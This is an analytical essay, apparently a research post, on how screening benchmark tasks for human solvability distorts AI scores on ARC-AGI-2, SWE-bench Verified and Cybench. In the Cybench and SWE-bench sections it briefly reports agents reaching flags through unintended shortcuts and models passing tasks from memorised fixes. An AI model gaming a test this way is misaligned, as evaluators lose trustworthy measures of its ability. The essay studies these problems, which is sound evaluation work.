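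When $k = 0$, the weight $1/k$ is undefined. *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) states that, for volunteer health studies, every member of the population must have a positive chance of taking part. The more flexible methods in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) allow a person's chance of taking part to depend on the outcome that the survey measures, but they still require everyone's chance to be above zero.

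Tasks with a very small positive chance of surviving the filter also cause problems. Reweighting would remove the bias on average, but it can make the score depend heavily on a single task. For example, if a benchmark contains 99 tasks with a weight of 1 and one task that had a 2% chance of survival, that task has a weight of 50 and determines a third of the score.

Builders must also estimate $k$, and a few testers per task give only a rough estimate. Asking a language model to predict what people will find hard is probably not an adequate substitute. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of exam question difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual difficulty for students, and GPT-4.1's had a correlation of 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more closely with one another than with the students' results, so averaging several models might not help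 much.

Without further assumptions, the builder can only set limits on the model's score on all feasible tasks. If the filter removed ten feasible tasks in the example, the model might solve anywhere from none to all of them, so its score on all feasible tasks would lie between 42.5% and 55%. Even to calculate this range, the builder would need to know that ten of the unsolved candidates are feasible.

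The testers failed all 30 tasks that were either broken or too hard for them, and their failures alone don't show which were which. The right score would be 48.6% if all 30 were broken, but it could be anywhere from 34% to 64% if all 30 were feasible. To narrow the range, someone has to find out which of the unsolved tasks are feasible, for example by running the task writers' solutions.

### What extrapolation must assume

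Another approach is to infer how the model would perform on the missing tasks from its results on easier ones. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, offers a way to do this. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability $\theta$ and each task has a difficulty $b$. The probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

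A system has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Each additional unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

In the example, the original model's odds of success are 1.5 to 1 on ordinary tasks and 0.25 to 1 on hard ones, a sixfold drop. If the tasks the testers can't solve are harder than the hard tasks by the same amount again, the odds fall to about 0.042 to 1. That predicts a success rate of 4%, close to the true rate of 5%.

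The prediction for the newer model is also 4%, because its results on ordinary and hard tasks are the same as the older model's. But its true rate is 50%. No one could detect this difference from the filtered results, so the extrapolation's accuracy depends entirely on its assumptions.

One assumption is that a single number adequately describes a system's ability. This would be false for the newer model if, for example, the missing tasks required long calculations that exhaust people but not computers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found signs of such mismatches in METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. A standard statistical model that treats repeated runs as independent predicted that a system would either pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of the system–task pairs, but the actual figure was 83%. Particular tasks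 therefore seem to be easier or harder for some systems than the time humans need would suggest, and Nguyen and Fithian concluded that ability and difficulty together don't fully describe how a system interacts with a task.

Extrapolation also requires a difficulty for each missing task. If nobody has solved a task, the results suggest only that it is hard for those who tried, and without further assumptions its best-fitting difficulty in the Rasch model is infinite. METR estimates difficulty from the time humans needed rather than from model results, but there is no such time for a task that no tester completed, so the benchmark's builder would have to rely on an expert's guess.

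Predicting success on longer tasks also assumes that the relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond the range of the data. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve rather than a straight line and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was not much harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one, but a 5-hour task was much harder than either. Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the roughly straight line found elsewhere in the data. Extrapolating from the flat region alone would have greatly overestimated success on 5-hour tasks.

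### ARC-AGI-2 and the ceiling

Every test has a *ceiling*, a level of ability above which its scores no longer distinguish between systems. A known-solution filter lowers the ceiling by removing the hardest tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is a useful example because its builders documented the human testing, and AI scores on it have since risen from near zero to near perfect.

Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 people, who made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and succeeded in 62% of those attempts. A puzzle can contain more than one test grid, and it advanced only if at least two people each solved one or more of its grids within two attempts. After selection, the success rate per grid was 66%, and the average per puzzle was 75%.

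These human success rates are probably somewhat higher than new participants would achieve, because the same attempts seem to have been used both to select puzzles and to measure performance. Suppose five people try each of many puzzles, and each person has a 20% chance of solving any given puzzle. The puzzles that at least two people solve would have an average success rate of 45% in the test data, but new participants would still solve only 20% of them.

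In May 2025, the highest AI score that Chollet and colleagues listed for the semi-private evaluation set was 3.0%, by o3 and o3-mini. They regarded scores below 5% as mostly noise. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 95.0% for the company's new model. The same table of self-reported results lists 92.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 89.2% to 90.4% for three Claude models from Anthropic.

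All five models are within six points of each other. On a set of 120 puzzles, the size of the semi-private set, the two OpenAI models would differ by three puzzles. Yet in the same table, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

Part of that gap may come from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. Even the lower figure is far above GPT-5.6 Sol's score. ARC-AGI-3 tests different skills, so the gap doesn't prove that ARC-AGI-2 missed a difference in the ability to solve grid puzzles. But it does mean that similar scores near the ceiling are poor evidence of similar general ability.

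A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 is good evidence that a system can solve almost any puzzle of this kind that at least two of a handful of ordinary people can solve. This is a demanding standard, since the average participant failed about a third of the grids. But the claim that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles combines different people's successes, so it doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. For the original ARC puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* does report individual scores of 97% and 98% on the private set. A score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore well above the average participant's, but it can't show whether the system is better than the best human solvers.

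The remaining failures are also hard to interpret. If 2% of the puzzles were faulty and no system could pass them, those puzzles would account for two-fifths of the failures of a system that scores 95%. Even if no puzzles were faulty, a later system could improve on that score by at most five points, however much better it was at harder puzzles.

When systems solve every task, benchmark builders can still separate them by measuring how efficiently they do so. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize counts the actions a system takes, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, this still measures performance only on tasks that people can do.

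ARC Prize could get more direct evidence by running current systems on the puzzles it excluded from ARC-AGI-2 because fewer than two people solved them. Each puzzle has an intended answer, so ARC Prize could score the results. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the puzzle was feasible and that the filter had removed something a model could do. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the puzzle might be too hard for the system or might not have a unique answer.

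## What did SWE-bench Verified's screening remove?

OpenAI screened SWE-bench in 2024 to remove tasks that were impossible or unfairly scored. The screening removed over two-thirds of the tasks it covered, including about seven-eighths of those that would take an engineer more than an hour. OpenAI published its procedure, totals and the annotators' individual ratings, which allow a rough estimate of how many sound tasks were removed along with the faulty ones.

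### The procedure

OpenAI drew 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench and recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review them. Its engineers first rated 50 tasks carefully and used these to test applicants. The developers didn't have to know the software projects already, but they had time to learn each codebase. Three developers rated each task, working separately.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* contained two main questions, one about the issue text (the bug report or feature request) and one about the tests. Annotators answered each with a severity from 0 to 3.

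| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible interpretation | Accept most correct solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | May reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or about something else |

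The scikit-learn task described earlier, whose test demands a warning word for word, appears in the instructions as an example of a bad task. Its text gets a 2 because the user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting but then asks whether they are missing something, so it isn't clear that anything needs fixing. Its tests get a 3 because someone who made the function obey the setting, which is a natural reading of the report, would fail. The required warning names the versions in which the setting became obsolete (0.22) and in which support for it will end (0.24).

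OpenAI removed a task if any of the three annotators rated it 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem. Under this rule, each extra annotator makes a task more likely to be removed, whereas extra testers let in more hard tasks when one success is enough to keep a task. If each annotator independently has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, the task has a 51% chance of surviving three annotators and a 33% chance of surviving five.

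In return, few faulty tasks should get through. If each annotator misses a faulty task 40% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, all three would miss it only 6% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the filtering was probably "overzealous" and accepted this to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

At least one annotator flagged the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Altogether, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the sample, or about 1,160 tasks. It chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 539 or so.

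According to the SWE-bench website, annotators checked that the tasks are "solvable given the available information", but they did so without trying to solve any task from that information. Their instructions asked them to open the original pull request, which contains the fix, before rating anything. Someone who has just read the fix may find the issue text clearer than a solver would, and may not notice that a test depends on a detail found only in the fix.

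### Most flags were disputed

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automated ways to rate such tasks, reanalysed the released ratings. It kept the tasks on which all three annotators agreed on whether there was a severe fault, then removed some that its reviewers thought the annotators had misjudged. Adding those back gives the following counts, which match OpenAI's percentages to within one task.

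| | No annotator flagged it | Annotators disagreed | All three flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text | 1,049 | 589 | 61 |
| Tests | 660 | 718 | 321 |

All three annotators flagged the text in only 61 of the 650 tasks flagged for their text, and the tests in 321 of the 1,039 flagged for their tests. Even if these two groups don't overlap, they include only 382 of the 1,160 removed tasks. For at least two-thirds of the removed tasks, then, at least one annotator found the text acceptable and at least one found the tests acceptable.

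Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured the agreement in OpenAI's ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They report 0.41 for the tests and 0.21 to 0.24 for the issue text, below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for relying on such ratings. When they tried the procedure themselves, seven software engineering researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's ratings and then about 882 hours rating 840 tasks from a similar dataset. Their agreement was just as poor, and in one week their alpha for the tests fell slightly below zero.

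Alpha depends on how often two annotators disagree and how often each flags a task, so combining it with the counts above gives a rough idea of what a majority vote would have done. A majority would have flagged the text in about 11 to 15% of the tasks instead of 38.3%, and the tests in about 35 to 41% instead of 61.1%. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between a fifth and a half of the removed tasks had no majority flagging either their text or their tests.

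A lone objector may be right, since one careful annotator may notice a mismatch between the text and the tests that two others overlook. But the benchmark's contents depend heavily on the worst-rating rule and on which three people happened to review each task.

### Which tasks survived

The annotators also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours with the codebase. OpenAI reports that 77.8% of the sampled tasks were estimated to take less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains only 45 of these, even though OpenAI included as many as possible and picked the rest of the benchmark at random. If those 45 are all the longer tasks that passed the screening, the screening kept the following shares of tasks.

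| Estimated time | In the sample | Survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 1,322 | 494 | 37% |
| Over an hour | 377 | 45 | 12% |
| All | 1,699 | 539 | 32% |

The size of the human fix gives a partial check on this pattern. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that the fix changes an average of 5 lines for tasks rated under 15 minutes, 14 lines for tasks between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 lines for tasks between one and four hours. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that, in the released ratings, the fix averages 78 lines for tasks whose tests all three annotators rejected and 14 lines for tasks whose tests all three accepted. The fix averages 74 lines when all three rejected the issue text and 26 lines when all three accepted it.

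So the tasks that annotators agreed to reject resemble the long ones, and those they agreed to keep resemble the short ones. The comparison leaves out the disputed tasks, and a few very large fixes could raise an average. Size also predicts the verdict on a single task only moderately well. Of the several surface features tested in the study, such as the length of the description and of the fix, the best one correctly ranked a random pair of one rejected and one accepted task only 77% of the time.

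Some of the difference in survival between long and short tasks is probably justified. A larger fix introduces more function names, messages and behaviours, and the tests may rely on some that the issue text doesn't mention. OpenAI told annotators that such mismatches were the most common problem. Long tasks may be faulty more often than short ones, so their low survival rate doesn't by itself show that the screening removed sound tasks.

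### What GPT-4o's scores imply

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that the original had underestimated what agents could do. The same two scores also indicate how GPT-4o did on the tasks that OpenAI removed. If $r$ is its success rate on those tasks, then

$$0.317 \times 33.2\% + 0.683 \times r = 16\%,$$

which gives an $r$ of about 8%. GPT-4o must have solved roughly 93 of the 1,160 removed tasks, so at least some of them were feasible.

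How many were feasible determines whether 33.2% is too high or too low. If $f$ is the share of removed tasks that were fair, and all the kept tasks were fair, GPT-4o's score on every fair task in the sample would be

$$\frac{16\%}{0.317 + 0.683f}.$$

| Share of removed tasks that were fair | GPT-4o's score on all fair tasks |
|---|---|
| 8% | 43.0% |
| 24% | 33.2% |
| 50% | 24.3% |
| 100% | 16.0% |

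The first row gives the lowest share compatible with the scores. For that share to be right, GPT-4o would have to have solved every fair task OpenAI removed, which is implausible for a model that solved a third of the tasks OpenAI kept. The published 33.2% is too high if more than about 24% of the removed tasks (280 tasks) were fair, and too low if fewer were.

Between a fifth and a half of the removed tasks were not judged faulty by a majority of annotators. If the majority was usually right, the true share is more likely above 24% than below it, and 33.2% is probably an overestimate. But the annotators also missed many faults, so this is weak evidence.

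The calculation assumes that both scores come from the same pool of tasks, which is reasonable because OpenAI drew its sample at random. A more important assumption is that both scores used the same harness. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. If GPT-4o's 16% came from a weaker harness than its other score, it would have solved more than 8% of the removed tasks with the better harness.

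The third assumption is that a pass means the task was feasible. A model might instead have passed because it had seen the fix during training, or because weak tests failed to catch an incomplete fix. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen SWE-bench's tasks. If some of the 93 passes came from memorized fixes, the scores are weaker evidence that the removed tasks were fair.

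### Impossible tasks or hard ones?

OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated time and compared the average scores of several harnesses within each group before and after the screening. Scores rose within the groups, most clearly in the two groups of tasks under an hour, which contain the most tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks from every group, rather than merely making the benchmark easier. If the screening had only shifted the mix toward short tasks, OpenAI argued, the scores within each group would have stayed the same, as they appeared to for SWE-bench Lite.

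The shift toward tasks of under an hour is too small to explain the rise. If GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, it would have needed to solve 20.6% of the shorter ones to score 16% overall. Even then, the same success rates would give it only 18.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where 91% of tasks are shorter. The other 14.5 points must come from changes within the shorter or the longer tasks.

However, removing the harder feasible tasks within each group would have the same effect as removing impossible ones. For example, in a group of 100 feasible tasks, a model might solve 40% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half, for a score of 25%. If the screening keeps 40 of the easier tasks and 10 of the harder ones, the score rises to 34%. In a second group, of 74 feasible tasks and 26 impossible ones, the model might solve 25 of the feasible tasks. Removing the impossible tasks would also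 raise the score from 25% to 34%, so OpenAI's comparison can't distinguish between the two cases.

There are two reasons to think that the screening removed harder tasks within groups. First, tasks over an hour passed the screening a third as often as shorter ones, and this trend probably holds within groups too, since a 50-minute task is more like a 70-minute task than a 16-minute one.

Second, the time estimates leave out some of the difficulty. If an issue was too ambiguous to solve, the instructions allowed annotators to assume that someone had clarified it and to estimate only the remaining work. A task that needs hours of reading to work out what the user means, and then a three-line change, could therefore be labeled as taking under 15 minutes. Removing vague tasks takes out some of the hardest tasks in each time group, including some that can be solved. Brand and Denain similarly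 write that the annotation filters out loosely scoped issues that may have been solvable with more context.

SWE-bench Lite shows that a benchmark's mix of tasks can shift without raising the scores within groups of tasks. But Lite's tasks were not selected by asking annotators to reject those with vague text or narrow tests, so it provides little evidence about the effect of that screening.

Results on the removed tasks would be better evidence of whether they were impossible or only hard. As models improve, they eventually solve hard tasks but keep failing impossible ones, unless they have memorised the answer or find a flaw in the scoring. GPT-4o's 8% suggests that OpenAI removed tasks of both kinds, but doesn't show in what proportion.

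### Faults that the screening missed

The first detailed estimate of the faults left in SWE-bench Verified was reassuringly low, at between 5% and 10% of the tasks. Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, took the five best submissions on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 to be faulty, using criteria they regarded as strict. Applying the same rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved gave 10%.

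OpenAI found more flawed tasks in its February 2026 audit. Of the 138 tasks it audited, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. Even if the other 362 tasks in the benchmark had none, that would be 16% of the benchmark. The difference may partly reflect the effort involved, since at least six engineers reviewed each task and another team checked every problem they reported.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue text never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. The fix for one task in sympy, a mathematics library, resolved three reports, but the agent receives only the third. According to OpenAI,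 models often fixed the problem described and then failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

All these tasks had passed three annotators. If the annotators had overlooked faults independently, few faulty tasks would have got through, so they probably tended to overlook the same ones. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reached a similar conclusion from the released ratings. It discarded 148 (22%) of the 660 tasks whose tests no annotator had flagged, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue text didn't give. OpenAI had given its annotators a scikit-learn task with this same fault as an example.

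That 22% may be too high. One of the study's examples is a task in Django, a web framework, whose tests expect an error message ending in "invalid int value: 'twelve'". Python's standard argument parser produces this wording, so a correct fix would probably print it without the programmer having to guess. Whether a test is unfair can depend on how much the solver is expected to know, which may also be why the annotators disagreed so often.

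Reading a task also can't show whether it will run. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the benchmark, lists 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out because they don't work reliably on its machines. Some need network access, for example, and others require incompatible software versions. Other evaluators' runs had already solved 11 of the 16, so most of these tasks can be solved on some other setup. The page still gives the estimate of 5 to 10%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

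These faults also affect the GPT-4o calculation, which treated every kept task as fair. If 16% of the kept tasks were impossible, the break-even point would rise from 24% to about 32% of the removed tasks. An underestimate would then be more plausible, because GPT-4o could not have passed some of the kept tasks it failed.

### Withdrawal and near-perfect scores

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended that other developers do the same. Its reasons were the faulty tests and *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions during training.

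OpenAI first noticed this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue text doesn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about what they remembered. All three could reproduce the human fix or details of the issue text for at least some tasks.

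Scores kept rising after the withdrawal. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard that the company has since archived because scores had saturated, lists Claude Opus 5 first in September 2026 with 97.0%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. If the 82 tasks with serious flaws had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, but Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of them.

Contamination is one explanation. A model might also find the answer in the test environment, which is why Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix. Or the auditors may have been too strict. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a strong model might solve some of them by guessing a function name from the project's conventions. We can't tell from the leaderboard how much each of these contributed, so a pass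 on one of these tasks isn't good evidence that the task was fair.

### What the missing long tasks do to a score

Vals AI also breaks its results down by estimated time, so we can reweight them to restore part of the original mix. The last column of the table gives each model's score if 22.2% of the tasks took over an hour, as in OpenAI's sample, instead of 9%.

| Model | Under an hour | Over an hour | Published score | Score with the original mix |
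|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 13% | 54.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 27% | 69.0% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 73% | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 91% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 100% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

For the two oldest models, the shortage of long tasks adds about six points to the score. The effect shrinks as models improve, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro it reverses, because that model passed all 45 long tasks. The covariance formula predicts this pattern when success stops depending on the features that got tasks removed. Contamination may also have contributed to this pattern, since a memorised fix is no harder to reproduce if it took an engineer three hours to write.

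The six-point correction assumes that the 45 surviving long tasks are typical of the original 377 and that faults are equally common among long and short tasks. It is too large if long tasks were faulty more often, and too small if the surviving long tasks were easier and more clearly described than those removed. With only 45 long tasks, a single task changes a model's long-task score by more than two points.

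The screening removed many faulty tasks, but it did not ensure that the rest were solvable, since at least 16% of them still had serious flaws. There is also no good evidence that it preserved a fair spread of difficulty. Long tasks make up 9% of the benchmark, which is representative only if long tasks were about a third as likely to be sound as short ones, for example if 80% of long tasks and 40% of short ones were faulty. OpenAI's ratings don't establish a difference that large, because most of the flags that led to tasks being removed were disputed.

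## What is lost when hacking challenges are chosen by first solve time?

Cybench takes its 40 tasks from capture-the-flag hacking competitions and grades their difficulty by first solve time. The first team to solve a challenge usually earns extra points or a prize, so teams have a reason to be quick.

A challenge that nobody solved has no first solve time, so it can't be placed on this scale. Few challenges seem to have been left out of Cybench for that reason. The bigger losses come from the length of the competitions and from the choice among challenges that teams solved.

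### How Cybench chose its tasks

Zhang and colleagues first compared competitions on their published solutions, how many of their challenges worked, and how easy those challenges were to run. They also wanted professional-level events, and recent ones (2022 to 2024) so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. They took 17 tasks from HackTheBox's 2024 event, 12 from the 2022 and 2023 editions of SekaiCTF, 9 from GlacierCTF 2023 and 2 from HKCert.

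Within these events, they looked for challenges that resemble real hacking work, cover six categories and have a fairly even spread of first solve times on a logarithmic scale. The times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, with a median of about 52 minutes. These were general aims, so choosing between two similar challenges required judgement.

The solution script for each task couldn't reveal unintended shortcuts. In an early version, an agent could directly open the machine that held the flag, and in another case an agent found the flag in cached data. Zhang and colleagues found these shortcuts by reading the agents' runs, and then removed them.

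First solve time has a clear advantage over the point values that some earlier collections of hacking tasks used, because it is based on a team's actual performance. Organisers assign points before anyone has tried the challenge, so they have to guess how difficult it is.

What a score means also depends on the first solve times the builders chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, the best result in the main experiment. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each task by the logarithm of its first solve time, the same run scored 8.4%. Neither figure estimates the share of all hacking challenges that the model could solve, because the builders didn't sample from all challenges.

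### How many challenges went unsolved

There are partial records of unsolved challenges for three of the five events.

| Event | Tasks in Cybench | Challenges that no team solved |
|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox 2024 | 17 | None |
| SekaiCTF 2022 | 4 | None of the 41 that the organisers list |
| SekaiCTF 2023 | 8 | At most 7 of 42 |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | Unknown |
| HKCert 2022 | 2 | Unknown |

At HackTheBox, eight teams solved every challenge. Project SEKAI's *SEKAI CTF 2022 Challenges and Solutions* (2022) lists at least one solve for each challenge it covers, but it covers only "the majority" of the event's challenges, so the organisers may have left out some that nobody solved. *SekaiCTF 2023 Writeup*, by a member of the winning team, reports that the team solved 35 of the 42 challenges. Other teams may have solved some or all of the remaining seven, so at most seven challenges went unsolved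 among the 981 teams.

Even if nobody solved those seven, the effect on a score would be moderate. Suppose a benchmark contained the other 35 challenges and a model solved 60% of them. If the missing seven were sound and the model solved none of them, its score on all 42 would be 50%.

Organisers have a reason to avoid writing challenges that nobody will solve, since these don't help rank the teams. Much of the truncation of the hardest tasks therefore probably happens when organisers decide what teams can solve in a weekend.

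### The solved challenges that Cybench left out

Cybench's longest task, Robust CBC, comes from SekaiCTF 2022 and has a first solve time of 24 hours 54 minutes. But ten teams solved it, and 11 of the competition's 41 listed challenges had fewer solves. Cybench doesn't include any of the seven challenges with one to four solves, or any of the six that the organisers put in their highest difficulty grade. All of these challenges had first solve times, so the need for a first solve time can't explain their absence.

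All four tasks that Cybench took from this event are cryptography tasks, as are 16 of the benchmark's 40 tasks overall. As a result, the range of difficulty varies greatly between categories.

| Category | Tasks | Longest first solve time |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 16 | 24 h 54 min |
| Web security | 8 | 5 h 30 min |
| Reverse engineering (working out what a program does) | 6 | 6 h 8 min |
| Forensics | 4 | 1 h 18 min |
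| Miscellaneous | 4 | 4 h 4 min |
| Exploitation (taking control of a program or system) | 2 | 1 h 15 min |

Exploitation is an important skill in real attacks, but Cybench tests it with two tasks, and the first team to solve the harder one took 75 minutes. SekaiCTF 2022 listed five exploitation challenges, three of which only two teams solved. Cybench's range of first solve times, up to 25 hours, therefore describes cryptography and is misleading about how hard the other tasks are.

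Omitting hard challenges matters more for strong systems than for weak ones. Suppose the seven challenges with at most four solves were added to Cybench. A model that solved 7 of the original 40 tasks and none of the new ones would drop from 17.5% to 14.9%. A system that solved all 40 could score anywhere from 85% to 100%, and its results on the existing tasks would not show where in that range it falls.

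### The fastest of many teams

A first solve time is the minimum of many attempts, so it depends on how many teams take part. A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose $n$ teams work independently on a challenge, and each team's solving time has an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$. This means that a team that hasn't yet found the answer always has the same chance of finding it in the next minute. The probability that one team is still unsuccessful after time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$, and the probability that all of them are is

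$$\left(e^{-t/\tau}\right)^n = e^{-nt/\tau}.$$

The first solve time again follows an exponential distribution, with mean $\tau/n$. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the expected first solve time. Zhang and colleagues list 4,493 teams for HackTheBox and 831 for Glacier. In this model, the expected first solve time for the same challenge would be $4{,}493/831 = 5.4$ times as long at Glacier as at HackTheBox. If it were an hour at Glacier, it would be 11 minutes at HackTheBox.

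The difference should be smaller in real results, partly because a large event attracts many beginners, who have almost no chance of being first on a hard challenge. If the larger event has only twice as many teams that can solve the challenge, the expected first solve time falls by half rather than by a factor of 5.4.

Every team also needs a minimum time to read the files and write the attack. Suppose this takes 30 minutes, and the fastest team at the smaller event spends another 30 minutes finding the idea. With 5.4 times as many teams, the time to find the idea falls to about 5.5 minutes, but the total only falls from 60 minutes to about 35.5. Also, teams don't all start with the same challenge, so the number working on any one challenge in the first hour may be far below the number registered.

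First solve times are also noisy under the model. For two equally hard challenges at the same event, there is a 50% chance that one first solve time is more than three times the other. A larger turnout shortens both times on average but leaves this ratio just as variable. A minimum working time would reduce the noise, but a challenge first solved in 40 minutes still isn't reliably harder than one first solved in 20.

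We can check this against the number of solves. In the model, teams solve a challenge at a steady rate until a large share of them have finished, so the expected number of solves is roughly the length of the event divided by the average first solve time. SekaiCTF 2022 lasted 48 hours, according to pwn.college's challenge archive, *SekaiCTF 2022*.

| Challenge | First solve time | Solves predicted | Actual solves |
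|---|---|---|---|
| FaILProof | 1 h 0 min | 48 | 62 |
| EZMaze | 3 h 24 min | 14 | 11 |
| Diffecient | 7 h 34 min | 6 | 7 |
| Robust CBC | 24 h 54 min | 2 | 10 |

The predictions are somewhat too high because the organisers released the challenges in several waves, so some were open for less than 48 hours. The model still predicts the first three well, but it fails on Robust CBC. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since at a steady rate of ten solves in 48 hours, the first would take at least 25 hours less than 1% of the time. Perhaps every team needed many hours of work, or a hint made the challenge easier later. Either way, Robust CBC looks much more exceptional by first solve time than by number of solves. Diffecient had fewer solves, but its first came more than 17 hours sooner.

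A benchmark builder could combine the two measures. In the toy model, the typical error in estimating difficulty is as large as the difficulty itself when the estimate uses a single first solve, and falls to about a third of the difficulty when it uses ten solves.

### How the times were recorded

The 5.4-fold difference is based on the assumption that each event's figure is the fastest time among all its teams, but the HackTheBox figure covers only some of them. The competition's website doesn't list first solve times, so Zhang and colleagues looked up the eight teams that had solved every challenge and used the earliest time among them. Another of the 4,493 teams may have been faster on any given challenge, so the recorded times are upper limits on the true first solve times.

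This could reverse the expected distortion. If the eight had been ordinary teams, the toy model would make HackTheBox's recorded times about 104 times as long as Glacier's for the same challenge, instead of 5.4 times shorter. They were among the strongest teams, so the real effect must be far smaller. But a challenge with a recorded time of nine minutes at HackTheBox may well be easier than one with the same time at Glacier.

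Results from the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 fit this explanation. Eleven tasks have first solve times of 11 minutes or less. The models succeeded in 28 of 56 attempts on the seven tasks from HackTheBox, and in 3 of 32 attempts on the four from Glacier and SekaiCTF. With so few tasks, other differences between the events could also explain the gap.

The order in which teams try challenges affects the times too. For HackTheBox and Glacier, Zhang and colleagues measured times from the start of the event. A team that solves four 15-minute challenges one after another finishes them at 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. If four members work in parallel, the team finishes all of them at 15 minutes. The fourth challenge can therefore have a recorded time of 15 minutes or an hour, even though its difficulty is the same. If most teams leave the challenges that look hard until later,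 the recorded times exaggerate the gap between easy and hard ones. SekaiCTF's figures are better in this respect, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted each challenge's release time.

The two HKCert times are rough estimates. For MOTP, the login challenge described earlier, the organisers announced the first solves 4 hours 52 minutes into the event. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the challenge came out in a second wave, at four hours, so they recorded 52 minutes. If it was available from the start, the correct time would be more than five times as long. The turnout is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give more than 500 teams for HKCert, but *HKCERT CTF 2022 Writeups*, a participant's page about the event, has a ranking of 309 teams.

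These figures also differ from METR's human times, which measure how long one person works on a task. A first solve time is elapsed time for a team. It may be shorter than the total effort, because several people may have worked on the challenge at once, or longer, because it may include sleep. A first solve time of 24 hours 54 minutes could therefore overstate or understate how long one expert would have to work.

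### What first solve time predicted in 2024

Despite these problems, first solve time predicted the early results well over a wide range. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the eight models one attempt per task, with up to 15 rounds of running a command and reading the output.

| First solve time | Tasks | Tasks that at least one model solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 minutes | 11 | 8 |
| 20 minutes to about an hour | 11 | 0 |
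| Over an hour, up to 4 hours | 12 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 5 | 0 |
| Over 8 hours | 1 | 0 |

Without help, no model solved any of the 29 tasks with first solve times above 11 minutes. Cybench has no task between 11 and 20 minutes, so the boundary could be anywhere in that range.

Below the boundary, first solve time poorly predicted whether models would solve a task. All eight models solved one task with a time of nine minutes, but none solved another with a time of four minutes. Zhang and colleagues' detailed results show 31 successes in 88 attempts (35%) at tasks of 11 minutes or less, although they write that most of these attempts succeeded. A noisy measure would produce this pattern, because it can separate tasks that take minutes from tasks that take hours, but not one short task from another.

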